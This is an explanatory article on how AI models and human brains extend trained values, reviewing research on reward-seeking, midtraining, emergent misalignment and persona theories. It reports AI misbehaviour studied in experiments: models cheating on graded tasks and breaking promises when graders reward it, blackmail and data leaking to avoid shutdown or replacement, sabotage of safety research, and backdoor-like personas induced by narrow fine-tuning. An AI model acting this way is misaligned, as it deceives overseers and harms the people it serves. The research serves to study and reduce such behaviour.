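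| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed graders would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, at least in coding tasks. They don't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since the researchers' definition covers both. They also don't test the prediction about variety, because the four versions differed in how much training they had received. Testing it would require several runs with different mixes of environments. With only one run, it is also unclear how much of the result was due to chance early in training.

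### Reward-seeking in some situations but not others

The toy model gives reward-seeking a separate probability in each environment, so a model could end up seeking reward in some and not others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that seems to have had this result. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, including new ones, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things when they told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

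*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* offers a possible explanation. Suppose training alternates between different objectives, such as imitating good answers and earning reward. If the model can easily tell the two kinds of training apart, and what works in one does badly in the other, it may learn a separate policy for each and a way of switching between them. If the same strategy works in both, a single general policy is more likely. A critic replied that training teaches a model when to switch only if it returns to each objective repeatedly or mixes them. The essay's account is a conjecture, but it suggests that variety favours a single general motive only if the environments reward compatible behaviour.

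### Prior and reward as joint causes

In the standard replicator equation, a behaviour's final log-odds are its starting log-odds plus the advantage it has accumulated in training. Bayes' rule has the same form in logarithms, with the starting log-odds as the prior. A behaviour that begins at 1 in 100 needs an accumulated advantage of about 4.6 to reach even odds, and one that begins at 1 in 10,000 needs twice that, about 9.2. In the *Physics of RL* model, the rarer behaviour needs about 100 times as much as the more common one, because learning is also slower for rare behaviours. How far reward can make up for a low prior therefore depends on which equation is closer to real training. In both, a behaviour with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

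Some evidence suggests that such calculations work for language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a replicator-type equation to predict the effects of reinforcement learning from two measurements made before training: how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. The developers set one constant from a single run, then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. Using the same constant, the developers could also predict whether a given reward function would make an unwanted behaviour more or less common.

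*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on those it encountered in pretraining. Sometimes this selection contributed more to the model's gains than improvements in the strategies themselves.

Developers who want less reward-seeking can therefore try to make it rarer before reinforcement learning starts, or reduce its advantage by correcting graders that reward the wrong things. Beam's developers used the second approach on milder habits, such as needless formatting, by filtering answers and changing the reward. Correcting graders can remove the advantage of reward-seeking over a sincere wish to help, but it does not train a model that already seeks reward to stop.

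## How language models extend trained values to new situations

A language model leans towards some values before anyone rewards it. These leanings come mostly from text, whereas the agents in the mazes started with random weights and got theirs from their design and from chance. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict how a vast number of documents continue, and many of those documents are about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a short story that a version of Claude helped to complete when it had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, the network has to keep track of what each character wants and believes.

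A language model finishes pretraining with representations of many kinds of character and of the reasons people give for their actions. A value is much easier to acquire if the learner already has the concept, as in the earlier example of a robot with a rich world model. Developers can therefore change the prior by adding text, for example in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on chosen documents.

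Most of the experiments below fine-tune the model to imitate example answers instead of rewarding its own answers. The same ambiguity remains, because many different values fit the same set of examples, just as many fit the same set of rewards.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of such a prior. A Model Spec is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. The researchers wrote two specs for an assistant with particular tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these tastes to a concern for affordability, and the other to an attachment to America.

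The experiment used two copies of pretrained Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. Each copy trained on varied invented documents discussing one of the specs. Both copies then trained on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed its tastes in cheese. These chats fit either value, as well as an assistant that cares only about cheese.

The researchers measured how often each model expressed its spec's value on subjects outside the cheese chats. The model with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model with the America documents more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs with different random seeds.

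Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese chats. These models expressed the values less. This may be because the chats, although they favour neither value over the other, give evidence about whether the assistant is the character in the documents.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 100 that it is the thrifty assistant in the documents rather than an ordinary assistant with no cheese preference. The thrifty assistant would choose cream cheese over Brie 90% of the time, and the ordinary one 50%. Each chat in which the assistant prefers cream cheese multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so ten chats raise them to about 3.6 to 1. The same chats would support a patriotic assistant just as strongly, but this model has no documents about one. The numbers are invented, but they show how both the documents and the chats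 can be necessary.

The specs named the values explicitly, so the experiment shows that developers can supply an interpretation of ambiguous training. It doesn't show which value a model would learn from the cheese training alone.

### The same method on safety-related behaviour

Li and colleagues then applied midtraining to a more serious problem. They wrote a spec explaining, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI system with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. They midtrained models on documents about this spec, then trained them on simple chats that followed it.

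In the test, the model runs a company's email and learns that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The chats included nothing much like this situation. The researchers compared their method with one based on deliberative alignment, in which the model trains on example answers that include written reasoning about the spec.

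| Model | Harmful actions at the start | After chats with written reasoning only | After midtraining and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining alone did far worse than midtraining followed by fine-tuning. The advantage of midtraining depended on the amount of fine-tuning. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many example chats to reach the same result. But with up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run. The shrinking advantage is what we should expect of a prior, which matters less as evidence accumulates.

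The researchers also asked whether it is better to explain rules or to write more of them. They compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They differed more in how often the models misused the rules, by reinterpreting a safety policy to justify doing harm:

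| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Reasons for the rules | 2% | 0% |

A model given only a rule can extend it to a new case in many ways, some of them self-serving. Fewer of these extensions are consistent with both the rule and the reason for it.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A model can infer a motive from its training even when developers add no documents. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning it. As intended, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of this kind.

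The fine-tuned GPT-4o also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to the values its developers intended, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

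Several comparisons help identify the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, which made it more compliant but not malicious. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The effect disappeared, so Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention that the examples imply.

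The training data need not contain anything harmful in itself. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model again gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, though mainly when the questions were formatted like the training data.

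Emergent misalignment also appeared in a pretrained model that had no assistant training. Since this base model answered everything with code, the researchers embedded their questions in a small web program. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the version trained as an assistant. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on assistant training, which makes the pretraining text a more likely source.

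Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause broad changes that have little to do with morality. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him, so a filter that checked each one for harmful content would have removed nothing. The model still adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

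### The persona account

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic attribute these results to the characters, or personas, that a model learns to simulate in pretraining. On their account, later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. When a model trains on an answer, the answer is evidence about what sort of character would give it, and the Assistant becomes more like that character. For example, someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century, and someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious.

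Bayes' rule makes the account more precise. Suppose the Assistant could be a conscientious, careless or malicious programmer, and that these characters write insecure code without warning in 2%, 40% and 80% of cases respectively. The table shows how the probability of each character changes as insecure examples accumulate.

| Insecure examples | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
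| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 80.5% | 16.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 55.2% | 44.1% |
| 5 | Under 0.001% | 23.8% | 76.2% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters are about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities hardly change. When developers can't avoid training on bad behaviour, they use this effect by adding a request for the behaviour to the training prompt, so that the behaviour no longer implies a bad character. This is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

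Wang and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening the pattern made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a pattern the model had already learned from text.

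Marks and colleagues expect gradient descent to reuse such characters, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes, because the characters are a ready-made way to act coherently across many situations. This claim about inductive bias is plausible, but it leaves open why the model doesn't learn something narrower, such as an assistant that is malicious only when it writes code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about follow-up research, reports that the general solution had lower loss than the narrow one and withstood disturbances better. If so, the model learned general misalignment partly because it fit the data better.

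### What the persona account leaves unexplained

By the calculation above, the probability of a malicious character would be almost exactly 100% after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. The account could explain this gap by adding more characters, or by assuming that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities less than Bayes' rule would, but then it would no longer predict how much bad behaviour to expect.

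The account also doesn't predict which character a model will infer. Insecure code could come from someone malicious, careless or sarcastic, and the account can explain any of these inferences after the fact. Marks and colleagues treat some strange behaviour as a failure to simulate the Assistant properly. For example, when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was trying to portray a character about whom it had contradictory beliefs. This explanation may be right, but allowing for failed simulations makes the account harder to refute.

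One experiment suggests that preferences trained into the Assistant can also affect what the model writes as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to report the result of a coin flip. Heads meant Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations of the message, the version with only pretraining typically gave the two results about equal probability.

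The account's largest gap is in explaining when behaviour spreads. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the account, describes an experiment in which learning to cheat on coding tasks led Claude to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Yet in the August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, a version of Claude that had learned to cheat still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Betley and colleagues' models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code, although a malicious character would presumably be equally malicious in plain English.

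To explain this difference, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, which it adopts without special instructions and which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas for particular contexts. The effects of training should spread to other contexts if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes only a local one.

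To test this, they trained two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, flattering users, and cheating on coding tests. They ran the training separately for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, which gave 120 trained models. They then measured each model's narrowness, which is how much more common the behaviour was under its training prompt than under other prompts. A model that mentioned goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under other prompts would have a narrowness of 60 percentage points.

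Behaviour that a model learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt moved the network's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more narrowly the behaviour learned under that prompt spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first and a third in the second.

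An intervention supports a causal reading. The researchers first trained a model given a "playful" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default, then taught it one of the behaviours under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery, from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Training the playful persona to respond like other unusual characters also reduced narrowness, but by less.

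How widely a model applies a newly trained behaviour therefore depends partly on unrelated earlier training. This is another form of path dependence. In the maze agents, earlier training affected which features gained value, while here it affects which situations the new behaviour appears in.

### Which safety training carried over

The same question arises when developers want good behaviour to spread. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that in earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. In a longer report of the same name, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies.

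Kutasov and colleagues considered whether faulty rewards had encouraged the model to blackmail people in tests, but concluded that its safety training had mostly failed to generalise to those tests. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

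Training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, using answers in which the assistant behaved well, had surprisingly little effect, even though the tests measured exactly that behaviour. Answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better. The table gives average results on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

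| Added training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, which is quite unlike the tests. Training on this data still achieved the same result with about 1/28 of the text. The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

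A model could get a low score on these tests just by learning to handle such tests, so the researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering many kinds of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios.

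Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories were about difficult everyday conversations and none specifically targeted blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the stories need to show healthy ways of thinking, as theirs did, or whether any stories about kind AI characters would have the same effect.

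The experiments with advice and test-like scenarios used imitation, but the researchers say that using the same prompts with reward has similar effects. They also tested whether the benefits of the documents survive reinforcement learning, and found that models that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. But this test rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating, which is when reward-seeking is most likely to grow.

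### Where midtraining has little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a harder test. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related tasks, with no safety training.

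As expected, the copy with good examples chose the best answers on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, followed by the copy with no documents and then the one with bad examples. In open-ended chats, however, the copies with good and bad examples got similar scores on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy with bad examples behaved better than the one with good examples. When the models carried out tasks, all three had about the same average score.

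This counts against a simple version of the persona account, which would predict that documents about bad AI systems make the Assistant worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. Salience had a similar role in the maze experiments. If so, the model learned from the documents to distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour, but not which to adopt. OpenAI also suggests that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests.

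OpenAI's results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. Midtraining alone also did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments, and most of the benefit appeared when the model then trained on answers that illustrated the same principles. OpenAI's models had no such answers to learn from. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's described AI systems choosing between good and bad actions, while Li and colleagues' explained the principles of a particular spec written for the model being trained.

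The results of Kutasov and colleagues are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, because the documents Kutasov and colleagues used reduced blackmail with only generic fine-tuning afterwards. Blackmail is one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good examples outperformed the bad ones, so the effect on that behaviour may be real but unusually large. Heavy training on mathematics and code may also have worn away other effects. Putting both sets of documents through the same later training would help test these explanations.

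Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how far their successes extend. Most of their experiments used Claude's Haiku and Sonnet models. They saw improvements in every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but have no systematic evidence about whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They add that other developers' models might respond differently to the same training, which could partly explain OpenAI's weaker results.

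### What developers can set and what they can only observe

Developers now have some control over which explanations a model can draw on when it learns from ambiguous examples. They can first train it on documents they have written, and they can include reasons in the examples. These methods work best when the documents and examples agree.

Developers can also influence how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages changes to a chosen persona. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% of the time to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and accuracy improved as much as it did without the penalty. Developers can also aim for broader effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios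 and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas that the training didn't cover.

Predicting what a model will infer from data is much harder when nobody wrote the data to convey a value. According to Intelligibberish, AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments on narrow harmful training failed to predict the broad misalignment. Developers can find such effects only in the situations they think to test. They also can't assume that a prior from text will keep its influence as reinforcement learning grows. Marks and colleagues saw no clear decline in the usefulness of their account during 2025, when reinforcement learning expanded greatly, but they consider a future decline plausible.

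Even a model that has learned its developers' values thoroughly may not treat them as its own. After training models on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them some questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The two forms produced different answers, and still did with Claude Opus 4.5.

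## How the design of the human brain shapes human values

Language models learn about human values from text, but the people who wrote it acquired their values from experience, including rewards that evolution built into their brains. Babies don't need to learn from anyone that pain is bad, or that food is good when they are hungry. Adults also care about justice, fashion and strangers they will never meet. Humans are the best-studied example of a learner that develops values like these from simple rewards.

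### A learning part and a steering part

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. Byrnes thinks it starts out with no useful content, much like an untrained neural network, and builds both its world model and its plans from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution has largely fixed. It controls innate reflexes and supplies innate rewards for things such as warmth, food and company.

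In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the brain's steering part. A system that only learns to predict what it will see and hear acquires facts but no desires. MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning with a learned model, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start to pursue justice.

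An article about Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk reviews the biological evidence. A learning part of the brain needs only a fairly uniform structure and a learning rule, but a steering part needs many specific instructions, so we should expect the steering part to be more varied. In mice, a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are indeed in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

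These findings are stronger evidence that the steering part is complex than that the cortex starts out empty. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains innate modules for particular kinds of thinking. Others compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean the cortex has useful behaviour from the start. Even on Byrnes's view, the cortex has inductive biases, because its structure and learning rule affect which concepts it forms.

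### How innate rewards reach learned concepts

Suppose you make a mistake in front of a scientist you admire and feel ashamed. The steering part of the brain produces the unpleasant feeling, but it has no concept of a scientist. Evolution couldn't have supplied one, or specified which neurons in your cortex would represent it.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called thought assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each one receives signals from the learning part and learns to predict one thing that the steering part is about to do, such as trigger goosebumps, tears or a reward. Inputs that don't help the prediction lose their influence. Once trained, an assessor can respond to a thought and pass its prediction back to the steering part, which doesn't need to process the content of the thought.

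Laughter shows how this might work. A baby laughs when it detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles it. An assessor that learns to predict laughter could come to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, so that an adult eventually laughs at an awkward remark.

Songbirds provide some evidence that brains can generate rewards in this way. A young bird memorises an older bird's song. When the young bird sings, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. But no one has yet shown that the human brain contains the thought assessors Byrnes describes. According to an estimate in Asterisk, testing the theory could take years and require large brain-mapping projects.

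### Upstream and downstream generalisation

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes two points at which a learner can generalise to a new situation. In downstream generalisation, the learner expects the new situation to be good or bad because it resembles an old one, but the reward doesn't change. In upstream generalisation, the resemblance triggers an actual reward or penalty.

In Byrnes's example, the genome can build a detector for seeing a large spider, but not for knowing that one is hiding under the bed. Suppose seeing a spider has a reward of −10, and the learner initially values a hidden spider at −8 because it seems similar. Each time the learner thinks about a hidden spider, its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the reward it receives. These invented numbers illustrate why the two kinds of generalisation have different results.

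| Occasions with a hidden spider | Value with downstream generalisation only | Value with upstream generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 10 | −2.8 | −8 |
| 20 | −1.0 | −8 |
| 50 | −0.04 | −8 |

With only downstream generalisation, the learner gets a reward of zero each time and gradually stops minding. It could make itself feel better by closing its eyes. With upstream generalisation, the thought of the spider produces a reward of −8, which confirms the learner's estimate.

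Downstream generalisation can last if it prevents the learner from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a large reward, but they never take it, so they never correct their low estimate of its value. Byrnes considers avoiding the drug one of the clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation, although it is a wise decision from the person's point of view. Some people with an addiction alter their own rewards, for example by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

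Upstream generalisation also raises the question of why the assessor doesn't unlearn its response to the hidden spider. Byrnes answers this for compassion by proposing that a brain circuit learns to recognise other people with the help of innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. The circuit learns only when those detectors indicate that someone is present, but it continues to respond at other times, so the thought of a distant friend in pain can still hurt. This also explains how people can care about imaginary aliens without faces.

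A circuit that stops learning keeps whatever it has learned, including its mistakes. Byrnes acknowledges that pausing updates makes values depend on the order of experience, and leaves open how those values should extend to things the learner has never encountered.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on actions and their visible results. He says this includes almost every reward function in the research literature, with exceptions such as rewards for curiosity. He argues that a behaviorist reward function that penalises stealing teaches the learner to avoid getting caught.

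Suppose the orchard robot earns 1 point for each pear it takes from a neighbour's tree but loses 5 if the farmer sees it. It loses 4 points overall when the farmer sees the theft and gains 1 otherwise, so training favours stealing when the farmer isn't watching. If the robot instead lost the 5 points whenever it recognised that it was stealing, it would lose 4 points overall in both cases.

Byrnes thinks that many human social rewards depend on thoughts. You can feel pleased when you realise that an odd remark you heard an hour ago was a compliment. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans may feel proud while wearing them alone, because imagining the friends' approval is itself rewarding. Byrnes suspects that people do this thousands of times a day. If so, a person can care about behaving well even when nobody will see them.

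The brain's rewards don't make people reliably good. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on AI training, points out that human brains often reward lying, cheating and cruelty too. Penalising a thought also gives the learner a reason to avoid it. Someone who feels bad about animals in factory farms can help them, but can also stop thinking about them. Rewards and penalties for thoughts therefore work only as well as the brain circuits that recognise those thoughts.

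### Simulated learners that keep a caregiver's values

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a related process. Their agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gave it a social reward of 0.4 points for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left and the social reward stopped.

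An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, because the trip lost points once the caregiver had gone. If the square is five steps away, reaching it earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 points with her present and loses 0.225 without her. Turning on the spot loses no points, so in her absence the agent does best by staying where it is.

A second design included a separate network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When she left, its predictions replaced the missing rewards, and the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver stayed. In Byrnes's terms, the network provides upstream generalisation. It learns only from the caregiver's actual rewards, much as his circuit for recognising people updates only when someone is there.

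The internal reward also helped the agent learn new tasks. After training with one obstacle, the agent practised with five, guided only by its own reward network. It did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning, and not significantly worse than a copy that still received the caregiver's rewards. But each result was an average over only ten runs, so a small disadvantage could easily have gone undetected.

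When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer green squares. The agent had found loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. More data reduced such errors, with each doubling of the number of observed rewards cutting the network's average squared error about tenfold.

In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's path, so the agent had to move it. An agent with the reward network continued to help after the caregiver left, while an agent without it stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real caregiver might praise a child for moving the boulder, rather than wait for the other player to arrive. Given that praise, their agent would have learned to value moving boulders. It would need another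 bias to infer that the caregiver cared about the other player.

These simulations show that an internal reward can preserve values, but not that children have one. The researchers also built in the switch from social to internal reward, whereas a brain would have to work out when to switch.

### Shard theory and the dog's brain

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory also starts from a brain that learns from simple, built-in rewards. Turner argues that reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, and shard theory applies this argument to people. The resulting tendencies, or shards, include a child's liking for apples. Over time, many shards combine into what we call a person's values.

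One summary of the theory says that the formation of values depends heavily on the order of experience but not on architecture. A critic challenged this by imagining a human being with a dog's brain. Such a child would presumably never learn to speak, let alone argue about ethics, even with devoted human parents. A defender agreed that its values would differ from ours, and explained how shard theory accounts for this:

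| The brain in the human body | Prediction of shard theory | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A complete dog's brain | Different values | It finds different tastes and smells rewarding and has different abilities |
| A dog's brain with human reward signals | Different values | It may never learn to read, for example, and so never value reading |
| A brain of another design with human rewards and abilities | Similar values, given the same experiences | Architecture has no further effect |

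The defender compared the second child to a person with similar cognitive disabilities. Only the lack of the ability matters, not its cause. For example, deafness should affect a person's values in the same way whether it originates in the ear or the brain.

The disagreement therefore concerns the last row. Evidence from artificial networks doesn't fully support shard theory here. Three architectures relied on colour more than shape when both predicted the right answer, but changing a network's activation function could change which of two equally useful cues it relied on. Similarly, two brains could be equally able to learn about colour and shape but differ in which one they came to value.

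If Byrnes is right, it is also hard to give a dog's brain human reward signals without changing the rest of the brain. The steering part of a human brain could respond to injustice only if the learning part had a concept of injustice for a thought assessor to recognise. A dog's cortex might never form that concept, and then the human steering part would produce different rewards than it would in a human brain for the same events. We can describe this as a difference in rewards or in architecture, so part of the dispute is about how to classify the causes.

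### Values from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, puts more weight on language. On this view, which Millidge calls speculative, people learn concepts such as fairness mainly by hearing others talk, much as a language model learns them from text. Children often hear the words for these concepts alongside words like "good" and "right", so the concepts become prominent in their world models. Praise and blame then attach reward to the concepts.

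Innate rewards give clear guidance to someone who is cold or starving. Once those needs are met, the rewards leave many choices open, and Millidge thinks people then tend to ask what someone in their position should do. They get most of the answer from their culture.

Millidge also uses this account to explain why people's political opinions come in bundles. If two policies constantly appear together in speech, the brain represents them as similar, and approval of one spreads to the other even if they have no logical connection. Propaganda that merely repeats a phrase could work the same way.

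Variation between cultures fits this view. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that the same food may be painful to people in one place and pleasantly spicy to people in another, and that some societies encourage curiosity while others discourage it. Differences in innate rewards seem unlikely to explain all of this variation.

Byrnes can accept that culture supplies much of the content of our values, as long as innate rewards make us care about it. A teenager learns from friends which jeans are fashionable, but will care only if they want their friends' approval. Byrnes and Millidge disagree more about how independent of innate drives learned values become. Millidge thinks that the cortex can influence the reward signals that train it, and that people can act on a concept such as duty with little help from those drives. Byrnes traces even these motives back to the steering part of the brain.

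### Predicting one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that some of a person's values explain others, so we can infer what people want in situations where we haven't observed them. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion threatens it. If people acquired each value separately, we would need to observe them in every situation to know what they wanted.

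He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome, such as a sting, is the expected value of that outcome's occurring or not if o happens, minus the same expected value if o doesn't happen. Suppose the cousin values a sting at −500 and its absence at zero. If a scorpion in the room raises the chance of a sting from zero to 2%, its impact is 0.02 × (−500) = −10. With r(o) at zero, the cousin values the scorpion's presence at −10.

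Suppose someone has removed the scorpion's sting, and the cousin knows it. The impact falls to zero, so the formula predicts indifference. But many people would still want the animal out of the room. We could correct the prediction by adding the fright the scorpion causes as another outcome, or by making r(o) negative. Either correction requires knowing that harmless scorpions frighten people, which doesn't follow from a concern for health. Human observers can guess this because they would probably be frightened too.

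The proposal therefore works best for values that people hold as means to something else. It can greatly reduce what an observer has to learn about a person, but the observer still needs to know the person's basic values and beliefs. De Font-Reaulx also points out that these beliefs may be false. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, it is unclear whether an assistant should help them smoke.

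### The evolution analogy

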